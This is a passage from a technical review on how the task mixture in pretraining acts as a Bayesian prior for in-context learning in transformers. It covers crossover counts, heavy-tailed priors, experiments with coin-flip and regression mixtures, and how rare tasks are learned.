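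The altered rule overtakes ordinary addition between four and eight examples. Each added example shifts the answers less than the earlier ones did, rather than contributing a constant amount of evidence. The logarithm of the ratio of altered to ordinary answers rises by 2.5 between two and four examples, by 1.5 between four and eight, and by 0.4 between eight and sixteen. The ratio compares shares of answers over many prompts, not posterior weights, so the slowdown might come from a few prompts on which GPT-4 always uses ordinary addition.

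Lin and Lee also revisited Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely hurt performance with up to 32 examples. Using models that accept longer prompts, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2, they found that the error with random labels rises once there are enough examples. Their theory covers only linear functions and assumes noiseless labels in the prompt.

### From a prior weight to a prior density

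A continuous prior gives probability to ranges of slopes. The height of the prior at one slope is its *density*, and *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* proves a bound in which the density takes the place of the prior weight:

$$\text{average divergence}\;\le\;\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\ln\big(1/\pi(\theta^*)\big)}{T}\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of examples, $\theta^*$ is the true task and $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the prior density at that task. The left side is a posterior average of how much each task's data distribution differs from the true task's. The difference is measured by the *Rényi divergence* per example, which is related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence and has an adjustable parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The theorem allows dependent examples and almost any shape of prior, but it assumes a Bayes-optimal predictor.

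The remainder with $\log T$ arises because the posterior narrows as examples accumulate. The prior probability of a small interval of slopes is roughly the prior density times the interval's width. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of a density term, which stays fixed, and a width term, which grows as the interval narrows. In standard regression problems the width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which adds $\tfrac12\ln T$ nats for each coefficient, or 16.6 nats in total with eight coefficients and 64 examples.

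So the prior term falls as $1/T$ and the remainder falls more slowly, as $(\log T)/T$. For any one task, enough examples make the prior a minor part of the bound. With two discrete tasks, by contrast, the predictor has nothing left to estimate once it has picked the right one. The value of $\ln(1/\pi)$ also depends on the units of the coefficient and can be negative, so only differences in it between tasks or between priors are meaningful.

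A *Student-t* prior has heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning it gives more density to values far from the center. Its tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom parameter gets smaller. The table compares $\ln(1/\pi)$ for a single coefficient under the two priors, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance of the true task from the center | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
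| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 50.9 |

The Gaussian prior gives a smaller upper bound on the error at a distance of 2, but beyond about 2.8 the Student-t prior gives the smaller bound, by a rapidly growing margin. At a distance of 10, the Student-t's prior term is less than a fifth of the Gaussian's. Proving that the Gaussian predictor does worse would require a lower bound on its error, which the theorem doesn't supply.

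### Transformers on shifted tasks

The same paper tests the comparison on small transformers. Each regression task has eight coefficients, and a prompt holds up to 64 noisy examples. Each model trains on tasks drawn from either a Gaussian prior or a Student-t prior with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, with new tasks at every step. All the priors have the same variance. The test tasks come from a Gaussian whose center moves steadily away from zero. The Gaussian-trained model has the lowest error for small shifts, and the models trained on heavier-tailed priors do better for large ones.

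A second experiment uses the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, a random path that drifts back toward a mean. Each task is a choice of mean and pull strength, and the model predicts the next position from up to 32 earlier ones. Heavier tails again help under large shifts, and here they do little harm when there is no shift.

The direction of these results agrees with the theorem, but the prior is unlikely to be the whole cause. In the regression setting, an ideal predictor with a Gaussian prior would remove all but about 0.4% of the shift by the 64th example. The main comparison uses each model's lowest error anywhere in the prompt, which should favor late positions, where the prior hardly matters. The paper also reports that longer prompts helped less as the shift grew, and presents this as support for the theory. With an ideal predictor, longer prompts would help more as the shift grew, because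 a distant task leaves more error for the examples to remove. The paper used ridge regression as a baseline, which does the same calculation as a Gaussian-prior predictor if its penalty is set correctly, and its error stayed the same at every shift.

Much of the gap more likely arose because the Gaussian-trained networks had rarely seen large coefficients and never learned to handle them. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for task selection is indirect, since it measures prediction error and not the posterior. In a further test, giving unusual training tasks more weight in the loss slightly improved performance under large shifts. That result can't separate the two explanations either, because extra weight both raises a task's prior and strengthens the training signal for it.

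### Heavy tails with few pretraining tasks

Heavy tails have the opposite effect when the training set contains few distinct tasks. A second theorem in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* bounds the gap between a model's loss on its training tasks and its loss on new ones. With heavy tails, a few extreme tasks can account for much of the average loss, and a small sample may miss them or contain too many. For a guarantee that holds 99% of the time, one factor in the bound is 10 for a Student-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom and 1.7 for a prior with 10 degrees of freedom.

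In the regression experiments, too, models trained on heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage under large shifts when training reused a small, fixed set of tasks, and they regained it as the number of tasks grew. A developer who adds rare tasks to the mixture therefore also needs more distinct tasks.

Dependence between successive observations raises the requirement further. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks for a random process with long memory, but barely changed it for a version with shorter memory.

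### Tasks and instructions that pretraining never contained

When the prior density at the true task is zero, the logarithm is infinite and the bound gives no information. The paper's more general theorem bounds the error from using a substitute task that the prior does cover. This bound includes the divergence per example between the true task and the substitute, which more examples don't reduce. Even the best substitute can therefore leave a permanent error, as the 0.8 coin does when the flips come from a 0.6 coin.

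Tong and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which pretraining contained the task but never with the instruction that now accompanies it. For example, a speaker of Indian English may use "revert" to mean "reply" when prompting a model whose pretraining data mostly contained the word in code, where it means "undo". Strictly, an instruction with zero probability under the intended task rules that task out, whatever the examples show. Their theorem avoids this by giving the unfamiliar instruction a finite score, extended from the scores of familiar instructions along a path through the model's numerical representations of text. The pretraining data don't determine that score, so the guarantee depends on the chosen extension and applies to an actual model only to the extent that the model's predictions agree with that extension.

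If the score is finite, an unfamiliar instruction acts like a worse prior. Suppose it counts 5 nats against the intended task and each example provides 0.832 nats of evidence, as for the 0.8 and 0.2 coins. Overcoming the instruction then requires six extra examples in total, however often the prompt repeats it. Putting a different unfamiliar instruction beside every example is more harmful, because each one can cancel some of that example's evidence. If each instruction subtracts 0.5 nats, a task with a ratio of 99 against it needs about 14 examples instead of 5.5. If each subtracts more than 0.832 nats, no number of examples is enough.

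Tong and colleagues tried both arrangements on Qwen3-235B-A22B with three-digit addition. When every example used a multiplication sign but gave the sum, the probability of the correct digits stabilized as the number of examples rose toward 50. When the sign varied between examples, the probability kept fluctuating. These results agree with the theory, but they come from a single fixed question, and all of these signs probably had nonzero probability in pretraining.

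In a separate test, they asked models to name the sport associated with a country. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, eight examples that pointed to one rule gave 56% accuracy, against 16% for eight examples that fitted several rules. The larger model showed a similar gap, 60% against 20%. From the crossover formula, one would expect such a gap when the number of examples is the same but the evidence in each differs.

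If pretraining never contained the complete task, their theorem assumes that someone supplies a plan made of familiar steps. The model identifies each step from examples of that step, and the steps' errors add up. A plan with ten steps that each fail 1% of the time fails at most 10% of the time. More examples help the model identify the steps, but they don't remove errors from a step it has learned badly.

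Tong and colleagues illustrate this with Llama3.2-3B and seven-digit addition. One plan used six-digit addition and other simple operations, all of which they had trained the model to perform. Another plan included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model couldn't do reliably. This second plan performed worse than asking for the answer directly.

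## Transformers trained on mixtures with known weights

Researchers who generate the training sequences themselves know every prior weight, so they can compute the Bayes-optimal prediction after any prompt and compare a trained transformer's prediction with it. Small transformers have come very close to the optimum. Nearly all of these experiments give the tasks equal weights, so they show that transformers can learn a prior but provide little evidence about how the crossover count grows with the imbalance between task weights.

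### What a prior on coins is worth

Feder and Urbanke trained two copies of a two-layer transformer with 116,736 parameters, each on 1.28 million sequences of coin flips. One copy saw only coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, in equal numbers. The other saw biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Both models then predicted the same new sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the model trained on just those two biases had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other. The difference between the two ideal predictors was 2.290 bits, and the standard error was 0.015 bits for both differences.

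A short calculation shows where those bits come from. For a predictor that assumes only two equally common coins, not knowing which coin is being flipped adds 1 bit in total to its loss. A predictor that allows for every bias has to estimate the bias, which adds about 3.28 bits over the same flips and another half a bit each time the sequence doubles in length. The difference is 2.28 bits, which agrees with the measured values to well within their standard error.

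On new sequences from its own training mixture, the two-coin model's total loss exceeded the ideal by 0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0013. If a wrong prior caused all of that excess, the model's prior probability for the 0.8 coin would be between about 47% and 53%, instead of the correct 50%.

The rarer a coin is, the less a near-perfect loss narrows down its crossover count. If the 0.8 coin supplied 1% of the sequences, a model with the same excess loss could give it a prior anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%, and the crossover would come after 5.0 to 6.2 flips, compared with an ideal of 5.5. If the coin supplied only 0.01%, the prior could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.15%, and the crossover could come after as few as 8 flips or as many as 26, compared with an ideal of 11.

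### Telling families apart

In a harder test than choosing between two coins, Feder and Urbanke mixed three families of sources, each with 64 symbols and each supplying a third of the 19.2 million training sequences. In all three, the probabilities for the next token depend on the current one. In the *product* family, every token stands for a pair of symbols that evolve independently. In the *shared-base* family, one hidden set of token frequencies influences what follows every token. In the *uniform-base* family, no tokens are favored in this way.

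After four tokens, the next-token loss of a two-layer model with 544,256 parameters exceeded the ideal predictor's by 0.0197 bits in one training run and 0.0190 in another. A four-layer model with 3.45 million parameters reduced this gap to 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits. Not knowing the family raises the ideal predictor's loss on the same prediction by 0.073 bits. The two-layer gap is about a quarter of that increase, and the four-layer gap is 3% to 7% of it.

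When three families are equally common, not knowing which one is in use adds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the ideal predictor's total loss over a sequence. It had added only 0.18 bits by the fourth prediction, because so few tokens barely distinguish the families.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove how quickly this kind of uncertainty disappears in regression. Suppose the true family has prior weight $\alpha$ and the mixture contains $T$ families. After $k$ examples, the ideal predictor's expected squared error is at most

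$$\text{error with the family known} \;+\; 5B^2\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-Dk/2} + (T-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right).$$

The first part is the worst-case error of the best method that knows the family. $B$ limits the size of the function's values, $D$ is the smallest evidence per example against any wrong family, and $C$ depends on how much the evidence varies between examples.

The proof splits the possible prompts by how strongly their examples count against the wrong families. After $k$ examples, the evidence against each wrong family averages at least $Dk$. In all but a fraction $(T-1)e^{-Ck}$ of prompts, the evidence against every wrong family is at least $Dk/2$. In those prompts, the combined odds on the wrong families fall from $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ to at most $e^{-Dk/2}(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

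The prior odds therefore appear in the bound only as a factor, which exponential decay cancels after a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the odds. That number is twice the crossover count because the proof uses only half of the average evidence. The step about posterior odds also applies to coins. For the 0.8 and 0.2 coins at an imbalance ratio of 99, the term with the prior falls to about 5% after 18 flips, while the ideal predictor's average log odds reach the equivalent level after 9.1. The term for unlucky prompts takes about 60 flips to fall to 5%, whatever the ratio.

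The theorem assumes that every further example supplies at least $D$ nats on average, which need not be true of families that overlap. In Feder and Urbanke's three-family mixture, the shared-base and uniform-base families can produce many of the same transition probabilities. Even when a sequence is long enough to determine these probabilities, it may not identify the family they came from, and up to 0.59 bits of uncertainty about the family remains even with unlimited data. The log odds between two such families settle at a finite value, so a difference in their prior weights would always affect those odds. This would do little harm to the predictions, since both families predict the same next token once the transition probabilities are known.

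### Two and three kinds of regression

To test the theorem, Wakayama and Suzuki trained a 12-layer GPT-2 transformer on 12.8 million prompts. Half came from linear functions of five inputs, and half from nonlinear functions that first pass each input through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve. The coefficients averaged 3 in the linear family and −3 in the nonlinear one. The transformer's error closely followed that of the ideal predictor, and after three or four examples both matched a predictor given the correct family.

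These families are so different that the mixture would be poorly suited to measuring the effect of a prior. With these settings, the first example provides an average of roughly 29 nats of evidence if the function is linear and 13 if it is nonlinear. An imbalance ratio of 99 favors the more common family by only 4.6 nats, so on average a single example would more than overcome it. Some first examples provide almost no evidence because the inputs nearly cancel, and these probably account for the few extra examples that the models needed.

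A second experiment added a family that multiplies each input by its absolute value and varied the noise in the labels. Wakayama and Suzuki give no weights for this mixture. The table shows the ideal predictor's average posterior weight on the wrong families, followed by three mean squared errors after five examples.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Wrong families after 3 examples | Wrong families after 5 examples | Transformer's error | Ideal predictor's error | Error with the family known |
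|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.10% | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 0.25% | 0.282 | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 9.3% | 0.54% | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

Noise makes each example less informative. Between the third and fifth examples, the weight on the wrong families falls by a factor of 67 at the lowest noise level and 17 at the highest. These drops equal about 2.1 and 1.4 nats per example, respectively. If those rates held, an imbalance ratio of 99 would delay identification by about two examples at the lowest noise level and three at the highest.

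Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that the transformer quickly approaches the predictor that is told the family. This describes the noisiest case well, but at the lowest noise level, the ideal predictor's error after five examples is still eight times that of the predictor told the family, and the transformer's is twelve times. The wrong families hold only 0.1% of the weight by then, but their predictions can be so far off that a few bad prompts dominate the average error.

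The reported average squared distance between the trained two-family model's predictions and the ideal predictions was below 0.01. The average could be this low even if the squared distance were nearly 1 on a family that supplied only 1% of the prompts.

Two papers from 2023 had already shown that one transformer can handle several kinds of regression. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary linear regression and variants such as sparse regression, in which most coefficients are zero. These transformers did about as well on each family as specialists trained on that family alone. The specialists did much worse on one another's families, so the transformers trained on mixtures must have been using the examples to choose a method.

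Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, likewise found that their models made optimal or nearly optimal predictions for function families in the training mixture, with both short and long prompts. A badly wrong prior would hurt predictions most in short prompts, so this is mild evidence that the models had learned reasonable priors. Matching a specialist is still an insensitive test of a prior, because a twofold error in a starting weight barely moves the crossover.

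### One encoding in 259 million

Another experiment by Feder and Urbanke uses equal but very small prior weights. Each token again stands for a pair of symbols, but every sequence uses a new random table, or *encoding*, to assign 16 labels to the pairs. There are 259,459,200 distinguishable encodings, so each has a prior weight of about 1 in 259 million.

By Genewein and colleagues' limit, a weight of 1 in 259,459,200 adds at most log₂ 259,459,200, or 27.95 bits, to the ideal predictor's loss. Over 1,024 predictions, its loss was 27.50 bits higher than that of a predictor given the encoding. The difference is close to the limit because the ideal predictor has almost identified the encoding by the end of the sequence.

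Transformers needed more capacity here than they did for coins. Two-layer models lost 105 to 108 bits more than the ideal predictor. Eight-layer models with 25.8 million parameters, trained on four times as much data, lost only 9.6 bits more in one run and 8.5 in the other. These larger models trained on 25.6 million sequences, fewer than one for every ten encodings, so most of the encodings in the test must have been new to them.

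The eight-layer models had evidently learned one method for inferring any of the encodings from the text. A tiny prior weight is therefore not an obstacle in itself for a task that shares its structure with many others, but a rare task with a unique structure doesn't get this benefit.

### A prior supplied in the prompt

In all these experiments the prior comes from training and stays fixed afterwards. By contrast, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a small GPT-2 model to infer a prior from its prompt. Each prompt begins with 20 datasets of 50 examples each, and markers separate them from the examples of the task to be solved. Every dataset has its own regression function, whose eight coefficients all vary around one common average. That average differs from prompt to prompt and can lie anywhere between −8 and 8.

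An ideal predictor that hasn't seen the earlier datasets has to allow for coefficients with a standard deviation of about 4.7. The earlier datasets let it estimate the common average to within about 0.08, which leaves mainly the ordinary variation between tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.

Zhu and colleagues compared the transformer with two predictors, one told the true average and one that inferred it from the same 20 datasets. On linear regression, the transformer closely matched the predictor that inferred the average, and a transformer without the earlier datasets did consistently worse. With yes-or-no labels, the transformer without them did worse given five examples of the new task but had caught up by 20 examples, which were enough to outweigh the prior.

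Zhu and colleagues tested whether the transformer was treating the earlier datasets as extra examples of the new task. They kept five examples of the new task fixed and changed only the datasets before them. The model's predictions were much closer to those of a predictor with the correct prior than to those of one that pooled all the data into a single task.

A prior taken from the prompt can also make predictions worse. On real temperature records from 2019, adding two earlier datasets from the same region improved the model's average log loss on test data from −2.02 to −2.33. (Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) But when the model trained on the first half of the year and predicted the second, adding the earlier datasets worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13.

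A task's share of the training data, measured over all prompts, is the right prior weight at the beginning of a prompt, but that weight can change as the prompt continues. If a rare task usually appears alongside others like it in training, earlier material in a prompt can make the task likely before its first example.

### Sequences from outside the mixture

Earlier flips in a prompt can also act as a prior. After 128 flips of the 0.2 coin, the log-odds against the 0.8 coin are about 106 nats. If the coin then changes, an ideal predictor that assumes a single coin per sequence needs about another 128 flips to switch to the 0.8 coin. When Feder and Urbanke gave such sequences to their two-coin transformer, it was also slow to adapt, though it matched the ideal predictor less closely than before. 100 flips after the change, its loss was 0.17 bits per flip lower than the ideal predictor's.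 Assigning all probability to the wrong coin adds 1.2 bits of loss per flip, so the transformer had probably begun to switch somewhat early.

No training sequence switched coins or came from a coin with bias 0.4, so training did not optimize the model's accuracy in either case. On the 0.4 coin, the ideal predictor settles on the 0.2 coin and keeps losing an extra 0.15 bits per flip. The two-coin transformer stayed within 0.04 bits of the ideal predictor's loss throughout. In a similar test with a product source, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the token labels so that the training encoding no longer separated the two symbols. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor was still losing 2.30 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source, and a two-layer transformer was losing 2.31 more.

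A transformer can also outperform the predictor it was imitating. Zhu and colleagues tested one on a task whose average lay outside the training range of −8 to 8. The predictor that inferred the average could not infer a value outside that range, because its prior there was zero. With few examples of the new task, the transformer's predictions were closer to those of a predictor given the true average. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the transformer extrapolates to priors absent from its training.

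In their test of heavy-tailed priors, a model trained only on Student-t priors with about 20 degrees of freedom still worked at about 2.7, but it failed on much heavier tails. Models handled those only when the training data included similar tails. Feder and Urbanke note that Panwar and colleagues also found departures from Bayesian predictions outside the training families.

Transformers can also depart from the ideal predictor within the mixture. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), transformers matched the ideal predictor for their training tasks only when there were about 64 tasks or fewer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studies the same change by comparing models with two predictors, one that assumes each task is from the training set and one that assumes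 it is from the wider distribution the training tasks were drawn from.

### Equal and unequal weights

The table lists the mixtures whose weights are clear.

| Experiment | What the mixture contains | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feder and Urbanke, coins | Biases of 0.2 and 0.8 | Equal, 50% each |
| Feder and Urbanke, pooled families | Three 64-symbol families | Equal, a third each |
| Feder and Urbanke, hidden encoding | 259 million encodings | Equal |
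| Wakayama and Suzuki, two families | Linear and nonlinear regression | Equal, 50% each |
| Zhu and colleagues, heavy tails | Up to seven levels of tail heaviness | Equal |
| *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* | Three major tasks and a pool of minor ones | Unequal, 90% and 10% |

Only *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses unequal weights. Its three major tasks supply 90% of the training sequences, and the minor tasks split the other 10% evenly. The researchers vary the number of minor tasks to find out when a model stops memorizing individual tasks and starts relying on the examples in the prompt.

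Adding minor tasks to the pool makes each one rarer relative to a major task. If the major tasks are equally common, each is three times as common as a minor task that is alone in the pool, and 3,000 times as common as each minor task in a pool of a thousand. The pool's total share stays at 10%. A larger pool also makes each minor task harder to memorize, so if a model needed more examples for a minor task from a large pool, the cause could be the task's lower prior weight, competition from other minor tasks, or poorer learning of the task.

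There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same model at several imbalance ratios and measures the crossover count at each, though one may exist. (Arora and colleagues trained models on GINC, but used them to test priors fitted to behavior.) The evidence that transformers follow the logarithmic law is therefore indirect. Transformers come close to the ideal predictor at equal weights, and the ideal predictor follows the law at any weights.

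### An experiment that would test the logarithm

The coin models are small, so a direct test would take little compute. A researcher could train Feder and Urbanke's two-layer model at several ratios of the common coin to the rare one, once with biases of 0.8 and 0.2 and once with biases of 0.6 and 0.4, where each flip provides only 0.081 nats of evidence on average. The table gives the ideal crossover counts and how many of the 1.28 million training sequences would come from the rare coin.

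| Imbalance ratio | Sequences from the rare coin | Crossover, 0.8 against 0.2 | Crossover, 0.6 against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 128,000 | 2.6 flips | 27 flips |
| 99 | 12,800 | 5.5 flips | 57 flips |
| 999 | 1,280 | 8.3 flips | 85 flips |
| 9,999 | 128 | 11.1 flips | 114 flips |

Each set of crossover counts should form a straight line through the origin when plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, and the line for the more similar coins should be about ten times as steep. If evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, as the formulas with an added exponent allow, the lines would curve upward.

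The model's posterior weight on the 0.8 coin is easy to recover from its predictions, since it equals $(q-0.2)/0.6$ when the model gives heads a probability of $q$. This works best near the crossover, where $q$ is close to 0.5. Before any flips, the ideal $q$ at a ratio of 9,999 is 0.20006, only 0.00006 above its value at zero weight. The coin model of Feder and Urbanke typically missed the ideal probability by about 0.0015, which would be too large an error to recover its starting weight. The researcher could also test prompts with a chosen range of leads of heads over tails, instead of averaging over thousands of random prompts.

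The main difficulty is that the rare coin gets fewer training sequences as the ratio rises. A late crossover at a ratio of 9,999 could mean that the law fails, or that the model learned the coin badly from only 128 sequences. One check is whether the predicted probability of heads settles at 0.8 on long prompts, as it should if the model knows the coin. Another is to train for longer. Giving the rare coin 12,800 sequences at the same ratio takes 128 million sequences in total, a hundred times the original amount.

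A control that needs less compute would first train the model on equal numbers of both coins, then continue training at the chosen ratio. The model would already have learned both coins, so the second stage would mainly have to change their prior weights. It would have to run long enough for those weights to settle.

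## When a task is too rare to be learned

A rare task has a low prior weight, and because it also contributes little to the training loss, the model may learn a poor version of it or nothing at all. Each example then provides less evidence for the task, so the crossover comes later than the logarithm of the imbalance ratio predicts.

### How poor learning weakens the evidence

Write $\hat p_B$ for the model's learned version of the rare task B, and suppose that the model has learned the common task A perfectly. On examples from B, the log odds then rise by an average of $D(p_B\|p_A)-D(p_B\|\hat p_B)$, so the crossover count becomes

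$$n^*\approx\frac{\ln R}{D(p_B\|p_A)-D(p_B\|\hat p_B)}.$$

The subtracted term is the extra loss per example from learning B imperfectly. If it is as large as the original evidence, task A predicts B's examples at least as well as the model's version of B does, so adding examples no longer favors B.

The table applies this to the 0.8 and 0.2 coins. The learned biases are made-up values that move toward the common coin's bias as the 0.8 coin gets rarer.

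| Imbalance ratio | Learned bias of the 0.8 coin | Evidence per flip | Crossover if learned perfectly | Crossover with the learned bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.832 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 0.740 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 999 | 0.4 | 0.497 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| 9,999 | 0.25 | 0.166 | 11.1 | 55.6 |

At a ratio of 9,999, the crossover takes five times as many flips as the logarithmic law predicts. Even after the crossover, the predicted probability of heads settles at 0.25. More examples can overcome the rare coin's low prior weight but can't correct the model's poor estimate of its bias.

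Training does little to prevent these errors. The learned bias of 0.25 at a ratio of 9,999 is much further off than the 0.6 at a ratio of 99. But because the rare coin supplies so few of the flips, the larger error raises the average training loss on long sequences by only 0.00007 nats per flip, less than a tenth as much as the smaller error does.

A shortage of data would not explain such errors with coins. An ideal learner that estimates a coin's bias from $m$ flips has an excess loss of about $1/(2m)$ nats per flip, which is 0.002 nats after a single training sequence of 256 flips. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) uses the general form of this rule, in which the excess loss is $(K-1)/(2m)$ nats per token for a task that draws tokens independently from a vocabulary of $K$. With 64 tokens in the vocabulary and 1,000 training tokens from the task,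 the excess loss is about 0.03 nats. An ideal learner could therefore learn simple tasks from very few sequences, so if a network fails to, the likely causes are its size and how it trains.

### Competition for a network's capacity

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 32 regression tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The tasks shared a layer of hidden units, but each had its own output layer, and the training procedure specified which task each input belonged to. The network never had to infer the task, so prior weights played no part and any effect of frequency had to come from learning.

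Each task depends on a series of features, which are independent directions in the input, and later features matter less. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network with $N$ hidden units keeps the $N$ features with the highest *utility*, defined as

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the importance of its $j$-th feature.

Suppose two tasks have frequencies of 99% and 1%, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and its tenth has slightly less than 0.01. A network with nine hidden units therefore uses all of them for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A tenth unit would go to the rare task's first feature. If the common task were 9,999 times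 as frequent as the rare one, the network would learn nothing about the rare task until it had 100 units.

With these features, the network width needed to begin learning the rare task grows with the square root of the imbalance ratio, while the number of prompt examples needed to recognise a well-learned task grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. A moderately rare task might need a few more examples, but a much rarer one might need a network several times as wide.

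The trained networks followed the predicted order. Wider networks learned the less frequent tasks better, and training up to ten times longer didn't help the narrow ones. Every network could learn any one of the tasks alone, so the narrow networks failed on rare tasks because of the other tasks in the mixture.

### Forgetting between rare examples

Limited capacity also makes it harder for a network to retain a rare task between examples of it. When a batch contains the rare task, the network's weights move toward a solution for it. Later batches of common tasks can move the same weights back. If the network has enough units to learn the common tasks well, their errors become small and produce only weak updates, so the rare task's features last longer.

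Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single hidden unit and two tasks. While the unit is mostly aligned with the common task, each update from that task multiplies its alignment with the rare task by about $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, 99 common updates leave 14% of the alignment with the rare task. After 999, about two parts in a billion remain, so the unit has almost no alignment with the rare task when it returns.

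One experiment separated forgetting from frequency by withholding the rare task for many steps and then putting all the missed examples into one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Every network retained less of the task after longer gaps, but retention fell much more steeply in narrow networks. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks briefly learned the task after each batch that contained it and then forgot it, while wider networks built on what they had retained.

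### A rare task inside web text

Huang and colleagues then tested language models from the OLMo family, whose training data and code are public. They trained five sizes, from roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted made-up tasks into this text at frequencies from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which they describe as roughly a thousand instances per batch down to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches would contain only about 5,000 instances.

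The tasks used 100 ordinary tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two tokens preceded a label indicating whether the first had the lower value. In modular addition, the answer was the token whose value was the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs appeared in training, and the other half tested whether the model had learned the rule.

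Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did, and each model learned the more frequent tasks first. On modular addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples before it learns to solve new ones. Huang and colleagues found that larger models more quickly developed the internal features needed for the comparison task, at a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, and for modular addition, at 7.8 × 10⁻³.

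Spacing also mattered. The loss on the comparison task was higher when the researchers inserted 100 instances every 100 batches than when they inserted one in every batch, even though the total was the same. In the model with 20 million parameters, updates from unrelated text had an average similarity of 0.10 to the direction that would improve the task, with a spread of 0.09, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Huang and colleagues attribute this to chance collisions between the task and the rest of the text. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average similarity was almost exactly zero and the spread was 0.02.

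These results are strong evidence that frequency affects learning, but they don't include a crossover count. The prompts for the inserted tasks contained no worked examples, and a model could solve the tasks only by storing the tokens' values in its weights. Huang and colleagues also didn't test very large models or ones trained for unusually long. They suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. Unlike enlarging the model, raising the frequency would also increase the task's prior weight.

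### Posterior weights inside a transformer

If a transformer has learned its tasks well, its internal activity can show how much weight it gives each one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* examines the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a transformer computes at each position and passes from layer to layer. For each task, the paper averages the hidden states over many long sequences and subtracts the average for all tasks. It calls the resulting direction a *task vector*.

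In the middle layers, the hidden state was close to the sum of a general average, a component for the current token, and a mixture of the task vectors. The mixing coefficients closely tracked the exact posterior weights as the prompt grew. This held for rolls of loaded dice, linear regression and *Markov chains*, in which each token depends only on the one before it. For Markov chains, the coefficients accounted for 98% of the variation in the posterior weights on new data, compared with 16% when random vectors replaced the task vectors.

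The researchers also set the coefficients to arbitrary values and let the transformer finish its computation. For dice, this reduced the divergence between its prediction and the corresponding mixture of tasks from 0.11 to 0.03 nats. The predictions followed the mixture even when several tasks had similar weights, so the transformer wasn't just selecting the most probable task. Feder and Urbanke had cautioned that a network could match the ideal loss without computing posterior weights, but these transformers appear to represent and use them.

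However, the test used three equally common tasks, so it doesn't show what happens when task frequencies are unequal. In that case, the coefficients should start at the tasks' shares of the training data, and a rare task's coefficient should rise later.

A similar pattern appeared in the language model Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt listed statements by one of three personas. As the prompt grew from 0 to 128 statements, that persona's coefficient rose from one third to 0.95. Nobody knows the true posterior for such prompts, so the rise shows only that the coefficient moves in the right direction.

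### Solving a rare task without storing it

The same researchers also used the unequal mixture in which three major tasks supply 90% of the sequences and a pool of minor tasks shares the rest. With few minor tasks, the transformer behaved like the ideal predictor for its training mixture, which predicts using the specific tasks in that mixture. As the researchers repeatedly doubled the pool, the transformer shifted toward a predictor for the whole task family, which can also handle tasks absent from training. That predictor relies on statistics of the prompt. For dice, it counts how often each face has come up. For Markov chains, it counts how often one token follows another, and for linear regression, it fits a line to the examples.

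A larger pool of minor tasks leaves less training data for each one and gives the transformer more tasks to store. When the researchers kept the amount of data per minor task fixed, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the hidden state from 32 to 512 numbers or training for longer only delayed it. The researchers conclude that too little data per task caused the shift, rather than too little capacity.

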